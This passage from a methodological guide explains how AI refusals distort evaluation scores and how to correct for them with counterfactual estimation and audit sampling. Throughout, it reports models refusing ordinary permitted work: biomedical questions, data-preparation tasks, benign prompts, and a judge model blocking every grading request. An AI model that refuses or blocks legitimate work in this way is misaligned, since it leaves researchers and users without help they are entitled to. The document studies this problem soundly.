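Answered-only accuracy is most misleading when an evaluator compares it with another model's accuracy on the whole test. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) tested Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on eight medical benchmarks. On MedQA, which has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. The other models refused almost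 no questions and scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on the whole set.

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matched or beat the other models on every benchmark once they excluded refusals. But the comparison is uneven because Fable 5's 96.6% covers only 1,051 questions, while GPT-5's 96.0% covers all 1,273. The paper does not report GPT-5's accuracy on the smaller set, but its other figures narrow the range of possible values.

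GPT-5 answered about 1,222 questions correctly. Fable 5 missed 258, refusing 222 and answering 36 incorrectly. The other three models, including GPT-5, all answered 215 of those 258 correctly. Even if those 215 included all 36 of Fable 5's wrong answers, GPT-5 must have answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions correctly. That leaves between 1,000 and 1,043 correct answers on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered, or 95.1% to 99.2%. Fable 5's 96.6% is within this range, so either model could be more accurate on the questions they both answered.

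The refused questions also differed in subject. Step 1 of the exam covers basic science, and 92.3% of the refused questions were from Step 1, compared with 45.1% of the answered questions. Fable 5 refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of questions from the later steps. Its score on the answered questions therefore gives clinical questions more weight than the full exam does.

The evidence is stronger on MedXpertQA Text, a harder set of specialist questions. Fable 5 scored 57.7% there with refusals counted as wrong answers, against 54.6% for GPT-5. Answering the refused questions could not have lowered Fable 5's score, so it leads however the refusals are treated.

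RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, is at the other extreme. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases and gave six answers that the researchers could score. Its first diagnosis was right in four of them, which is 67% of the scored answers and 0.36% of all cases. Neither figure is a useful estimate of its diagnostic ability.

*GlobeBench* (2026) shows how much the scoring rule can change several models' results at once. It tests how well models predict what a piece of software or a game would return after a given action. Of the 20 models tested, only four Claude models refused any questions. The right-hand column below is calculated from the paper's refusal counts and its scores on answered questions alone.

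| Model | Refused | Answered-only | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 44.9% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 44.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 36.6% | 21.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 36.8% | 7.3% |

The two Opus models appear equally good on the items they answer, but Opus 5.5 is much more useful because it answers more often. *GlobeBench* counts refusals as failures in its main results, since a simulator that returns nothing cannot continue a simulation. It warns against comparing the Claude models' scores on answered items alone with other models' scores, because each Claude model answered a different set of items. Fable 5.1, for example, refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games.

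Technical failures can affect these scores too. Fable 5.1 returned 82 empty or broken outputs, almost always after reaching its output limit, and the answered-only column counts them as wrong. Excluding them along with the refusals would raise its score from 36.6% to 40.0%, but it would also make the remaining test easier, because almost all of these failures came from very long tasks.

As with the picture ratings, a fair comparison uses only the questions that both models answered. If many models refuse different questions, there may be very few that all of them answered, so it is better to compare two models at a time. The evaluator should also report how the shared questions differ from the full test in topic and difficulty.

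### Refusals that follow the topic

Answered-only accuracy may not be a safe estimate of counterfactual accuracy, even if refused questions are no harder than answered ones. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a benchmark of life-science research tasks on public datasets. Fable 5 completed 108 of the 181 tasks that involved preparing data or checking an analysis (59.7%), but only two of the 22 tasks that asked for a hypothesis.

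The researchers estimated each task's difficulty from the scores of eight other models, where 0 means that all eight had perfect scores. The average difficulty was 0.31 for refused tasks and 0.26 for answered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.473).

Topic mattered much more. The 181 tasks belonged to 32 families of related analyses. Fable 5 refused every task in 12 families, none in 16, and some in the other four. It refused all ten data-preparation tasks on protein stability and structure, which were easy for other models, but answered all four tasks that linked predicted gene activity to disease, which were hard for other models.

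Huang and colleagues stress that the non-significant result does not show that the missing scores are missing at random (MAR). One reason is that Fable 5 usually treated all the tasks in a family the same way, so the 181 tasks behave more like 32 independent observations, and the test could miss a real difference.

Refusals can also depend on difficulty even when the refused and answered tasks are equally difficult on average. When the researchers divided the tasks into five groups by difficulty, the refusal rate was about 50% in the easiest and hardest groups and 28% to 42% in the middle three. Their statistical test mainly detects whether one set of tasks tends to be harder than the other, so it can miss this pattern.

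A more fundamental problem is that the test uses other models' scores. MAR concerns how Fable 5 itself would have done on the refused tasks, given what the researcher has recorded about them. Other models' scores are only a rough substitute, because Fable 5 might be unusually good or bad at protein analysis, and the benchmark contains none of Fable 5's answers to those ten data-preparation tasks.

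Huang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if Opus 5 took over the refused tasks. They combined results they had already recorded and did not run the two models together.

| | Preparing data | Checking an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, answered tasks only | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Fable 5 with Opus 5 as fallback | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| Opus 5 alone, all tasks | 85.3 | 81.7 |

The last two rows differ only on the tasks that Fable 5 answered, since both use Opus 5's results for the rest. The fallback combination scored lower, so Fable 5 must have done worse than Opus 5 on the tasks it answered, under the benchmark's weighting. Fable 5 looks better at checking analyses in the first row because that score counts only the tasks it answered, which were a more favourable selection.

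### The same model in different software

Coverage also depends on the software wrapper the evaluator runs the model in. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks in two wrappers. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code.

A difference this large can dominate a score. Suppose that in both wrappers the model is right on 60% of the tasks it answers. If refusals count as failures, it would score 30% in Pi and 50% in Claude Code.

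The cause is unclear. The wrappers give the model different instructions and may present the data differently. Some of the apparent answers in Claude Code may also have come from a fallback, so the logs are worth checking. LatchBio found the opposite pattern for Opus 5, which refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all of LatchBio's benchmarks outside biosecurity, so evaluators cannot assume that one wrapper always produces fewer refusals.

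The format of a question can affect refusals as much as the wrapper. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, gave Fable 5.1 the same forty digits in two forms. Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests when the digits were written compactly and 44% when they were separated by spaces. Eisner found a similar effect with logic puzzles hidden in fictional documents. Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles presented in formal notation but answered some of those written as prose.

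Fable 5.1 fared worse on Eisner's benchmark, where a filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 puzzles it answered, it recovered nearly all the hidden facts, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00. With missing answers counted as zero, its average was 0.023, the lowest of the 25 models. Eisner flags such results as lower bounds so that readers do not mistake them for a lack of ability.

Long tasks are also more likely to be refused, because a refusal can come at any step. In LatchBio's benchmarks outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. If each step had an independent 2% chance of being blocked, a ten-step task would finish unblocked 82% of the time and a hundred-step task 13% of the time. LatchBio reports that Fable 5.1 refused all of the longest tasks. Answered-only accuracy may therefore mainly reflect short tasks,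 which are often easier.

### Estimating the score without refusals

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, 2023) developed a way to estimate counterfactual accuracy, the accuracy a model would have if it answered every question. They call it the counterfactual score. Their method treats the unseen answers as missing data and predicts their scores from the answered questions. They studied classifiers that abstain when unsure, but the same mathematics applies to safety refusals.

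The method needs two assumptions. The first is that the scores are missing at random (MAR) given the question. Choe and colleagues show that this holds when the test data are independent of the model's training data, for the same reason that a labelling model's output cannot depend on a human label it is not given. The second is positivity, meaning that the model has a nonzero chance of answering each question.

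Suppose a test has 100 physics questions and 100 biology questions. The model answers all the physics questions and gets 80 right. It refuses 80 of the biology questions at random and gets 12 of the other 20 right. Its answered-only accuracy is 92 out of 120, or 76.7%, and its accuracy with refusals as failures is 92 out of 200, or 46%. Since it got 60% of the answered biology questions right, the best estimate is that it would get 60 right if it answered all 100. Its estimated counterfactual accuracy is then 140 out of 200, or 70%.

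Real questions differ in more ways than subject, so the analyst fits two statistical models. One predicts the score $\hat\mu(X)$ that the tested model would get on a question with features $X$. The other predicts the chance $\hat e(X)$ that it answers. The estimate combines them:

$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\bigl(S_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

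The first term is the predicted score for every question, answered or refused. The second term corrects the prediction where there is a real answer to check it against, and gives more weight to answered questions of a kind the model usually refuses.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it can be accurate when only one of its two models is right. If the analyst in the example predicts a score of 50% for biology instead of 60%, the first term gives 130 correct answers. The 20 answered biology questions contain two more correct answers than predicted, and each represents five questions, so the correction adds ten and brings the total back to 140. If the analyst correctly predicts 60% but misestimates the chance that the model will answer, the biology correction is zero and the total is again 140.

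Choe and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulations of 2,000 data points each, with classifiers that abstained near the boundary between two classes. With flexible statistical models, the method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals based on predicted scores alone missed it in 64% or 91% of the runs, depending on the type of model. With simple linear models for both predictions, even the doubly robust intervals missed it every time, because neither pattern was linear.

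The method fails when refusals are deterministic, meaning that the model always refuses the same questions. If it refused all 100 biology questions in the example, there would be no biology scores, so the counterfactual accuracy could be anything from 40% to 90%. Adding more physics questions would not help, nor would adding more biology questions if the model refused those too.

An estimate can still look reasonable when positivity does not hold. In one test by Choe and colleagues, two image classifiers made identical predictions but abstained when their confidence fell below different fixed thresholds. Their counterfactual scores were therefore equal, and the method correctly found no difference. The researchers explain that this worked because the classifiers abstained on similar images and happened to have similar scores on them, which an evaluator could not have known without the hidden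 answers.

Many of the refusals in this section look closer to the deterministic case. Fable 5 refused whole families of tasks in *DISCERN* and almost every case in RareBench. A statistical model could still estimate a score for these tasks by extrapolating from other topics, but the estimate would depend on Fable 5 being about as good at one topic as at another.

The MAR assumption can also fail for language models because, unlike these classifiers, they may give a different answer to the same question each time. If a filter scans the answer as the model writes it, the chance of a block can depend on the answer's quality. Okonkwo and colleagues found that 39 of Fable 5's 305 refusals on MedXpertQA Text came with substantial clinical reasoning. If the filter blocks detailed, correct answers more often than vague, wrong ones, the missing scores are missing not at random (MNAR), even given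 the full question.

Choe and colleagues propose solving the positivity problem through policy. Regulators could require a company to give evaluators a version of its model that answers at least a small, agreed share of the inputs it would normally decline. The evaluators could then estimate the hidden accuracy without seeing every hidden answer. They would also learn which inputs the deployed model declines, something they couldn't learn from a version that never refuses.

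Huang and colleagues have applied to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified research organisations safeguard settings designed for their field. They plan to report any results separately from those for the standard model. This is the right approach because the new scores would reflect a different filter. They would show what verified researchers can do with Fable 5, while most users would still face the original refusals.

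## Safety and bias tests that drop refusals or count them as good behaviour

When a model refuses a question in a test of ability, the evaluator loses an answer. In a safety or bias test, refusing is part of the behaviour under study, so a refusal can be the right answer, a mistake or a missing observation, depending on what the test measures.

### What a refusal means in each kind of test

Many safety tests consist of requests that a model should decline. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes SORRY-Bench as a set of 450 clearly harmful prompts in 45 categories. Refusing is the correct response to these prompts, so dropping refusals would remove the model's correct answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models still respond safely when an attacker disguises such requests. It generally rates whether each response treats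 the harmful act as acceptable and whether the response helps someone carry it out. A clear refusal gets the safest rating on both.

Tests of excessive caution count the refusal of a safe prompt as an error. On XSTest, a model that refuses everything gets all 200 unsafe prompts right and all 250 safe ones wrong, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports the two refusal rates separately. Without the safe prompts, an evaluator cannot tell good judgement from general caution. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave image generators both harmful prompts and harmless ones that looked harmful. Across generators and topics, safer responses to the harmful prompts were associated with more refusals of the harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.90).

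Counting every refusal as safe can also reward a model for reacting to a request's form rather than its content. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. These models may have detected the disguise and refused regardless of content, although misunderstood prompts or grading errors could also explain the result. Because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", the researchers recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

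A model can refuse less often and still become safer if it replaces refusals with safe partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give whatever help is safe, with cautions and alternatives, instead of refusing outright. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, a GPT-5 model trained this way gave safer responses than the older o3. The gain was 9 percentage points on prompts that could serve good or bad ends and 10 points on malicious ones.

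It therefore helps to record refusal and safety separately. The judge prompt in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) combines them by counting a response as safe if it contains nothing unsafe or refuses an unsafe request. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) instead asks its judges six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refuses, whether it is safe and whether it is helpful.

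Bias tests usually compare what a model writes about different groups. A refusal leaves no text to compare, so many studies drop it. But if the model refuses one group's requests more often, dropping the refusals removes evidence of unequal treatment.

### A bias test scored with and without its refusals

Kashif and colleagues measured what a bias test loses this way. Their prompts describe an American or a North Korean with one of six mental health descriptions, in one of five situations. One set of prompts asks how the model would feel about, for example, renting the person a room, and the other asks what action to take. Three small open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) produced 360 responses to each set. Curved apostrophes hid some of the refusals in the second set.

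All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama. Gemma and Mistral answered every prompt.

| | Prompts about feelings | Prompts about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed refusals, of 360 responses | 63 | 91 |
| Llama's refusals about North Koreans | 43 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Llama's refusals about Americans | 20 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 2.15 | 1.76 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 1.52 to 3.31 | 1.51 to 2.07 |

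The researchers then scored the responses with seven instruments. Two were word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), one was a classifier trained on toxic comments (toxic-bert), and four were language models prompted to judge whether a response was biased. They used each instrument to score the answers alone and then the answers and refusals together. The table shows the score or flag rate for North Koreans divided by the score or flag rate for Americans, so a value above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans.

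| Instrument | Feelings: without → with refusals | Actions: without → with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 → 1.95 | 0.98 → 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 → 1.18 | 0.92 → 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 → 2.03 | 6.19 → 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 → 3.78 | No responses flagged |

On every instrument except HurtLex, putting the refusals back made the responses about North Koreans look less biased, even though Llama had refused those prompts more often. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind, which kept their ratios near 1, and toxic-bert flagged no refusals.

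The ratios fell because the instruments treated nearly all refusals as unbiased responses. Let $b_g$ be the share of answers about group $g$ that an instrument flags, and let $a_g$ be the group's coverage. If the instrument never flags a refusal, its flag rate for all responses is $a_g b_g$. The ratio between North Koreans (N) and Americans (A) becomes

$$\frac{a_N b_N}{a_A b_A} = \frac{a_N}{a_A} \cdot \frac{b_N}{b_A}$$

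The three models together answered 122 of the 180 action prompts about North Koreans and 147 of the 180 about Americans, so the ratio of answer rates, $a_N/a_A$, is 0.83. The same formula applies to average scores, and multiplying Bias-Lexicon's original ratio of 0.98 by 0.83 gives the 0.81 in the table. A model appears less biased towards a group the more often it refuses prompts about that group.

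The HurtLex ratios moved in the other direction by accident. HurtLex splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and its list of hurtful words includes "can", so every refusal matched. With "can" removed from the list, the ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97.

A better judge would not solve the problem if it still read one response at a time. The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten of these it called the refusal itself a harm, describing it as unequal service. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans, because a single response does not show which group the model refuses more often.

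### Reporting refusals and content separately

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate and, separately, the bias found in the responses that the models completed. Llama refused 97% of action prompts about North Koreans and 55% of those about Americans. All seven instruments missed this disparity, but the separate refusal rates would show it.

The second part still needs care because refusals change which models supply the answers. Llama wrote 27 of the 147 answers about Americans in the action set (18%) but only 2 of the 122 about North Koreans (2%). If Llama writes differently from Gemma and Mistral, the pooled comparison mixes differences between models with differences between nationalities. It is better to report each model separately and compare only the prompts it answered for both groups. Llama has at most two such pairs in the action set, too few to measure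 bias in the content of its answers.

The study shows that this problem can occur, but not how common it is. The models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and only one of them refused. The prompts cover only two nationalities, and the researchers note that mentions of North Korea may trigger refusals related to sanctions rather than prejudice. They also designed the prompts to probe bias, so the refusal rates do not describe ordinary use.

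Larger models also refused unevenly in tests by Khorramrouz and Levy, which covered GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often to write harmful text about Jews and Muslims, and least often about Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently near the bottom. However, GPT-4o's refusal rates showed no statistically significant difference by gender.

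However, a high refusal rate means opposite things in the two studies. Refusing to write abuse about Muslims protects them and leaves the groups with lower refusal rates worse off, whereas refusing to advise on housing for a North Korean gives that person worse service. Readers cannot tell from a gap in refusal rates which group is at a disadvantage unless the report also describes the task.

### Bias questions that treat not answering as fair

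Other bias tests ask a model to choose between groups and often let it choose none of them. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silenced Biases* that these tests wrongly count refusals as fairness. They cite earlier work on BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In that work, GPT-4 declined to choose in 98% of cases, which left almost no choices in which bias could appear.

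The researchers wrote 4,800 questions that ask which of ten groups best fits a role, such as a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer. The five models in their main comparison gave usable answers to only 13% to 49% of the questions. To get more answers, the researchers suppressed the refusals and scored the answers the models then gave, so those scores describe altered models rather than the ones people use.

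The fairness measure is the share of choices that go to the most-chosen group minus the share that go to the least-chosen group. Suppose a model refuses 88 of 100 questions and picks the same group in the other 12. If the evaluator divides by all 100 questions, the difference is 12 percentage points, and the model looks fairly even-handed. Dividing by only the 12 answers gives a difference of 100 points. Neither figure shows what the model would have chosen in the 88 cases it refused.

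Those 88 cases are missing data in a study of the associations a model has learned, but not in a study of how the model treats users. In the second kind of study, declining to name a nationality as the most likely scammer is a valid result and arguably the right response. Many BBQ questions are also deliberately ambiguous, so "unknown" is the correct answer, and a model that selects it may be abstaining for lack of evidence rather than refusing on safety grounds.

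Himelstein and colleagues found that removing the "unknown" option only slightly reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B declined to choose on the ambiguous questions, from 73% to 69%.

### Judges that rate refusals more highly than people do

The judge model can introduce its own bias when it grades refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with users' votes on 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. A trained classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information.

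| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers: wins | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusals: wins | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: ties | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Ethical refusals: average points | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Technical refusals: average points | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The win rates exaggerate the disagreement because users declared many more ties. The last two rows correct for this by counting a win as one point and a tie as half a point. On that scale, GPT-4o still rated ethical refusals 0.12 points higher than users did, and Llama rated them 0.06 higher. Neither judge scored technical refusals higher than users did, so the effect does not seem to come from a general preference for short or cautious responses.

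Pasch found the same pattern after accounting for each response's length and similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users were the judges, 12 when GPT-4o was and 23 when Llama was. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama.

The effect on a general ranking is small unless a model refuses often. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model that refuses 10% of prompts on ethical grounds would score about 0.012 points higher per comparison than it would under users' votes. On a set of sensitive prompts where it refuses half the time, it would score 0.06 points higher, which could change the order of two models with close scores.

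These results do not show the judges were wrong, because a user who wanted help with something harmful has a reason to dislike a refusal. Pasch takes no position on whose verdict is better. The study did not test whether safety training caused the difference, and both judge models are now old. Still, an evaluator who wants to know what users prefer should compare the judge's verdicts on a sample of refusals with human votes.

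The wording of a refusal can also sway a judge when the response does not refuse. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took existing responses and added an opening apology that claimed the model could not answer, leaving the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. They then asked eleven judge models which version was safer, with a tie as the correct verdict.

The apologetic version had a net win rate of 97% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 83% with GPT-4o and 46% with Claude 3 Sonnet. Cohere's Command R Plus was almost unaffected, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology. In comparisons between two different models, adding an apology to one model's responses had a smaller effect, but it still raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges. A tested model that apologises and then complies could therefore seem safer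 than one that complies without apologising.

### Judges that refuse to grade

In some studies, the AI model chosen as a judge returns no verdict. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how heavily Gemini and ChatGPT moderate their responses on their public websites and through their APIs, using 100 sensitive statements and questions about religion, politics, hate, sexuality and crime. The researchers wanted one judge from each chatbot's developer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every request to judge moderation, citing safety, so they used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

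The paper does not investigate the cause. The sensitive statements quoted in each request are a likely trigger, because the same version of Gemini served as a judge in both *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. A judge that works in one study may therefore fail with another study's material or prompt.

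Replacing a blocked judge fills in the missing grades, but the choice of replacement can matter because the new grades may measure something different. When the judges decided which of ChatGPT's two responses was more moderated, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 47% of the time and Claude 14%.

A judge that refuses to grade only some answers is more dangerous than one that refuses to grade any, because a total refusal is easy to notice. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers to harmful requests. The judge refuses to grade 60% of the severely harmful answers and 10% of the mildly harmful ones. It grades the rest correctly, and the evaluator drops the ungraded answers.

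| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful answers | 100 | 20 |
| Mildly harmful answers | 100 | 160 |
| Harmless answers | 800 | 820 |
| True harm rate | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Severe answers graded | 40 | 8 |
| Mild answers graded | 90 | 144 |
| Coverage | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Measured harm rate | 14.0% | 15.6% |

Model A gives more harmful answers than Model B, and five times as many severe ones, but it is measured as safer because the judge most often declines to grade its worst answers. If a script recorded each missing grade as "safe", the measured rates of harmful answers would fall further, to 13.0% and 15.2%. The difference in the judge's coverage of the two models is a sign of this problem, so evaluators should report coverage for each tested model and have people grade a sample of the answers the judge declined.

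Collecting more answers would not correct this error. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to judge 300 records of AI agents' actions because some of its verdicts could not be read, leaving only 245 usable ones. The other replication judges had 200 each. The extra records kept the sample sizes comparable but would not have removed any bias caused by the missing verdicts. The paper does not attribute the unreadable verdicts to refusals, and they may have been formatting errors.

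A provider may also stop the whole evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions, which was one reason for testing only open models. It warns that interrupted runs can bias which data is selected. If the harmful prompts are sorted by topic or severity, a suspension removes all the later ones. Shuffling them would at least make the completed part more representative.

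Grading every response would not guarantee accurate grades either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four specialised safety judges against 6,642 human labels and found their average accuracy only slightly better than chance. The researchers selected responses that another automated judge had marked as harmful, so the sample was probably harder to grade than a typical test.

### Test questions that models will not write

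Models also write many of the prompts in safety tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026), for example, uses a model to generate short, direct requests that a well-aligned model should refuse. This is close to what the generator's own safety training teaches it to avoid. If it declines to write the worst cases or softens them, the finished benchmark doesn't show what was left out or toned down.

Losing test requests can raise or lower a safety score. Suppose a benchmark is designed to have 500 severe requests and 500 moderate ones, and the tested model refuses 98% of the severe requests and 80% of the moderate ones. Its refusal rate on the full set would be 89%. If the generator fails to write 60% of the severe requests and 10% of the moderate ones, 200 severe and 450 moderate requests remain, and the measured rate falls to 85.5%. The tested model looks less safe because more of the missing requests are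 severe ones, which it refuses most reliably. A model whose safeguards fail mainly on severe requests would look safer than it is.

A model that generates test prompts is likely to decline to write prompts similar to those it would decline to answer. If it is also one of the models tested for excessive caution, the missing prompts would hide many of its errors and give it an advantage over the others.

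*OVERT* documents model-written prompts that were too mild. To test image generators for excessive caution, Cheng and colleagues began with harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a largely synthetic dataset. Its violence prompts were questions such as how to knock out an opponent in a boxing video game, and many of its discrimination prompts were about unicorns or other invented groups. Because these prompts rarely caused refusals, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash write new ones on both topics, with stronger language and a wider range of human groups. They did not examine whether the model that wrote the original prompts had avoided harsher wording for safety reasons.

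They then ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta, and kept the prompts that it refused often enough. They acknowledge that this favours prompts Chameleon tends to refuse. This selection makes the test more sensitive, but its refusal rates do not show how often image generators refuse ordinary harmless requests.

Uneven topic counts can be another sign of a gap. The 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for *The Safety Operator* (2026) include about 46 on fraud and deception but only six on self-harm. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from the researchers' instructions rather than from refusals. Either way, fraud and deception have almost eight times as much influence as self-harm on an average over all the pairs. Even if a model refused all six harmful self-harm prompts, the 95% upper limit on its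 compliance rate for similar prompts would be 39%.

Some researchers choose a generator that will not refuse. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used an uncensored model because it could write harmful content without the researchers having to bypass safeguards. To check whether synthetic text could fairly replace real text, they had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. An automatic moderation tool still classed 184 of the rewritten posts as harmful, and tests on those 184 pairs found no significant difference between the real and synthetic versions.

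This supports the choice of generator, but it leaves out the 16 posts that no longer counted as harmful. Those rewrites may have been milder, or the moderation tool may have misclassified them. A generator's output therefore still needs to be compared with human-written material, even when its safety training has been removed.

Checking the prompts with more models has a similar weakness. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer from flawed source material, uses several models to verify its generated questions. The paper acknowledges that consensus cannot protect against blind spots they all share. If every verifier comes from a company that trains its models to avoid the same subjects, they may all fail to point out that one of those subjects is missing.

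Fixed targets for each topic make such gaps easier to see. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) drew its 100 prompts from two existing collections and set the number for each of seven categories in advance, including 15 on hate speech and 10 on self-harm. Maple and colleagues used 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, but they considered only requests that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve models. This rule excluded any request that all twelve refused, however dangerous it was.

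Equal counts also don't measure severity, since a generator can meet a target of 50 violent prompts with 50 mild ones. Benchmark builders should set targets for severity as well as topic and log every request the generator declines. They can then mix the generator's prompts with human-written ones and have people rate the severity of each without knowing where it came from.

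## Getting labels for the refused items

The most reliable way to learn what a tool's refusals have removed is to have people label a random sample of the refused items, called an audit sample. In a hate speech study, for example, researchers can use an audit sample to estimate the share of refused posts that are hateful, which they can't learn from the answered posts.

In the earlier dataset of 10,000 posts, the tool refused 760 and correctly labelled 1,400 of the others as hateful. Dropping the refusals gave a prevalence of 15.2%, while the true figure was 20%. Suppose the researcher draws 200 of the 760 refused posts at random, and people judge 158 of them (79%) to be hateful. The estimate becomes

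$$\frac{1400 + 0.79 \times 760}{10000} = 20.0\%$$

If $q$ is the hateful share in the audit, $m$ the number of posts audited and $M$ the number refused, the standard error from the audit is

$$P(R=0)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right)}$$

The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 19.6% to 20.4%. If the 10,000 posts are a random sample from a larger platform, sampling them raises the standard error to about 0.44 points.

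An audit of only 200 refused posts adds little error to the overall estimate, because its error is multiplied by the refused share, 7.6%. If people instead labelled 200 posts drawn from the whole dataset and ignored the tool, the standard error would be 2.8 points.

Treating the refusal itself as a label avoids an audit but can mislabel items. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, tested GPT-4o mini on about 500 memes, and it refused 144. They treated a refusal as a label of "hateful", although human annotators had labelled at least one of the refused memes, about India since independence, as not hateful. In the 10,000-post example, counting every refusal as hateful would give a prevalence of 21.6%. That is closer to the truth than 15.2%, but only because most of the refused posts are hateful, which the researcher would not know without an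 audit.

### How many posts to audit

Before the audit, the researcher doesn't know what share of the refused posts is hateful. Assuming 50% is safe, because that value gives the largest standard error. For a 95% margin of error $d$, the audit then needs $m$ posts:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{1+m_0/M}, \qquad m_0 = \left(\frac{1.96\,P(R=0)}{2d}\right)^2$$

| Margin of error on the prevalence | Posts to audit if the tool refused 760 of 10,000 | Posts to audit if it refused 2,000 of 10,000 |
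|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 52 | 323 |
| ±0.5 points | 172 | 869 |
| ±0.25 points | 410 | 1,509 |

Fifty-two labels would be enough to show that 15.2% is badly wrong.

A study that compares groups should usually audit each group separately. In the earlier two-group example, the tool refused 480 posts about group A and 280 about group B. If people audited 100 posts per group, they would find about 83 hateful posts for group A and 71 for group B. Both estimates come to 20.0%, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.4 points. A single random sample of 200 would also work here, with about 126 posts about group A and 74 about group B. But if only 20 of the refused posts were about a third group, a single sample would include only about five of them.

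A small first batch of labels can show where more would be most useful. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, studied which case notes experts should label to estimate the effect of street outreach on homeless clients. Their method labels a first batch at random, then gives more of the second batch to cases whose outcomes are hard to predict. It needed 43% to 91% fewer labels than random sampling to get equally narrow confidence intervals. Those savings are for treatment effects and may be smaller for estimating prevalence, but the same principle applies. If nearly all the refused posts with slurs in the first batch are hateful, and about half of those without slurs are, most of the remaining labels should go to posts without slurs.

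### Errors in the answered posts

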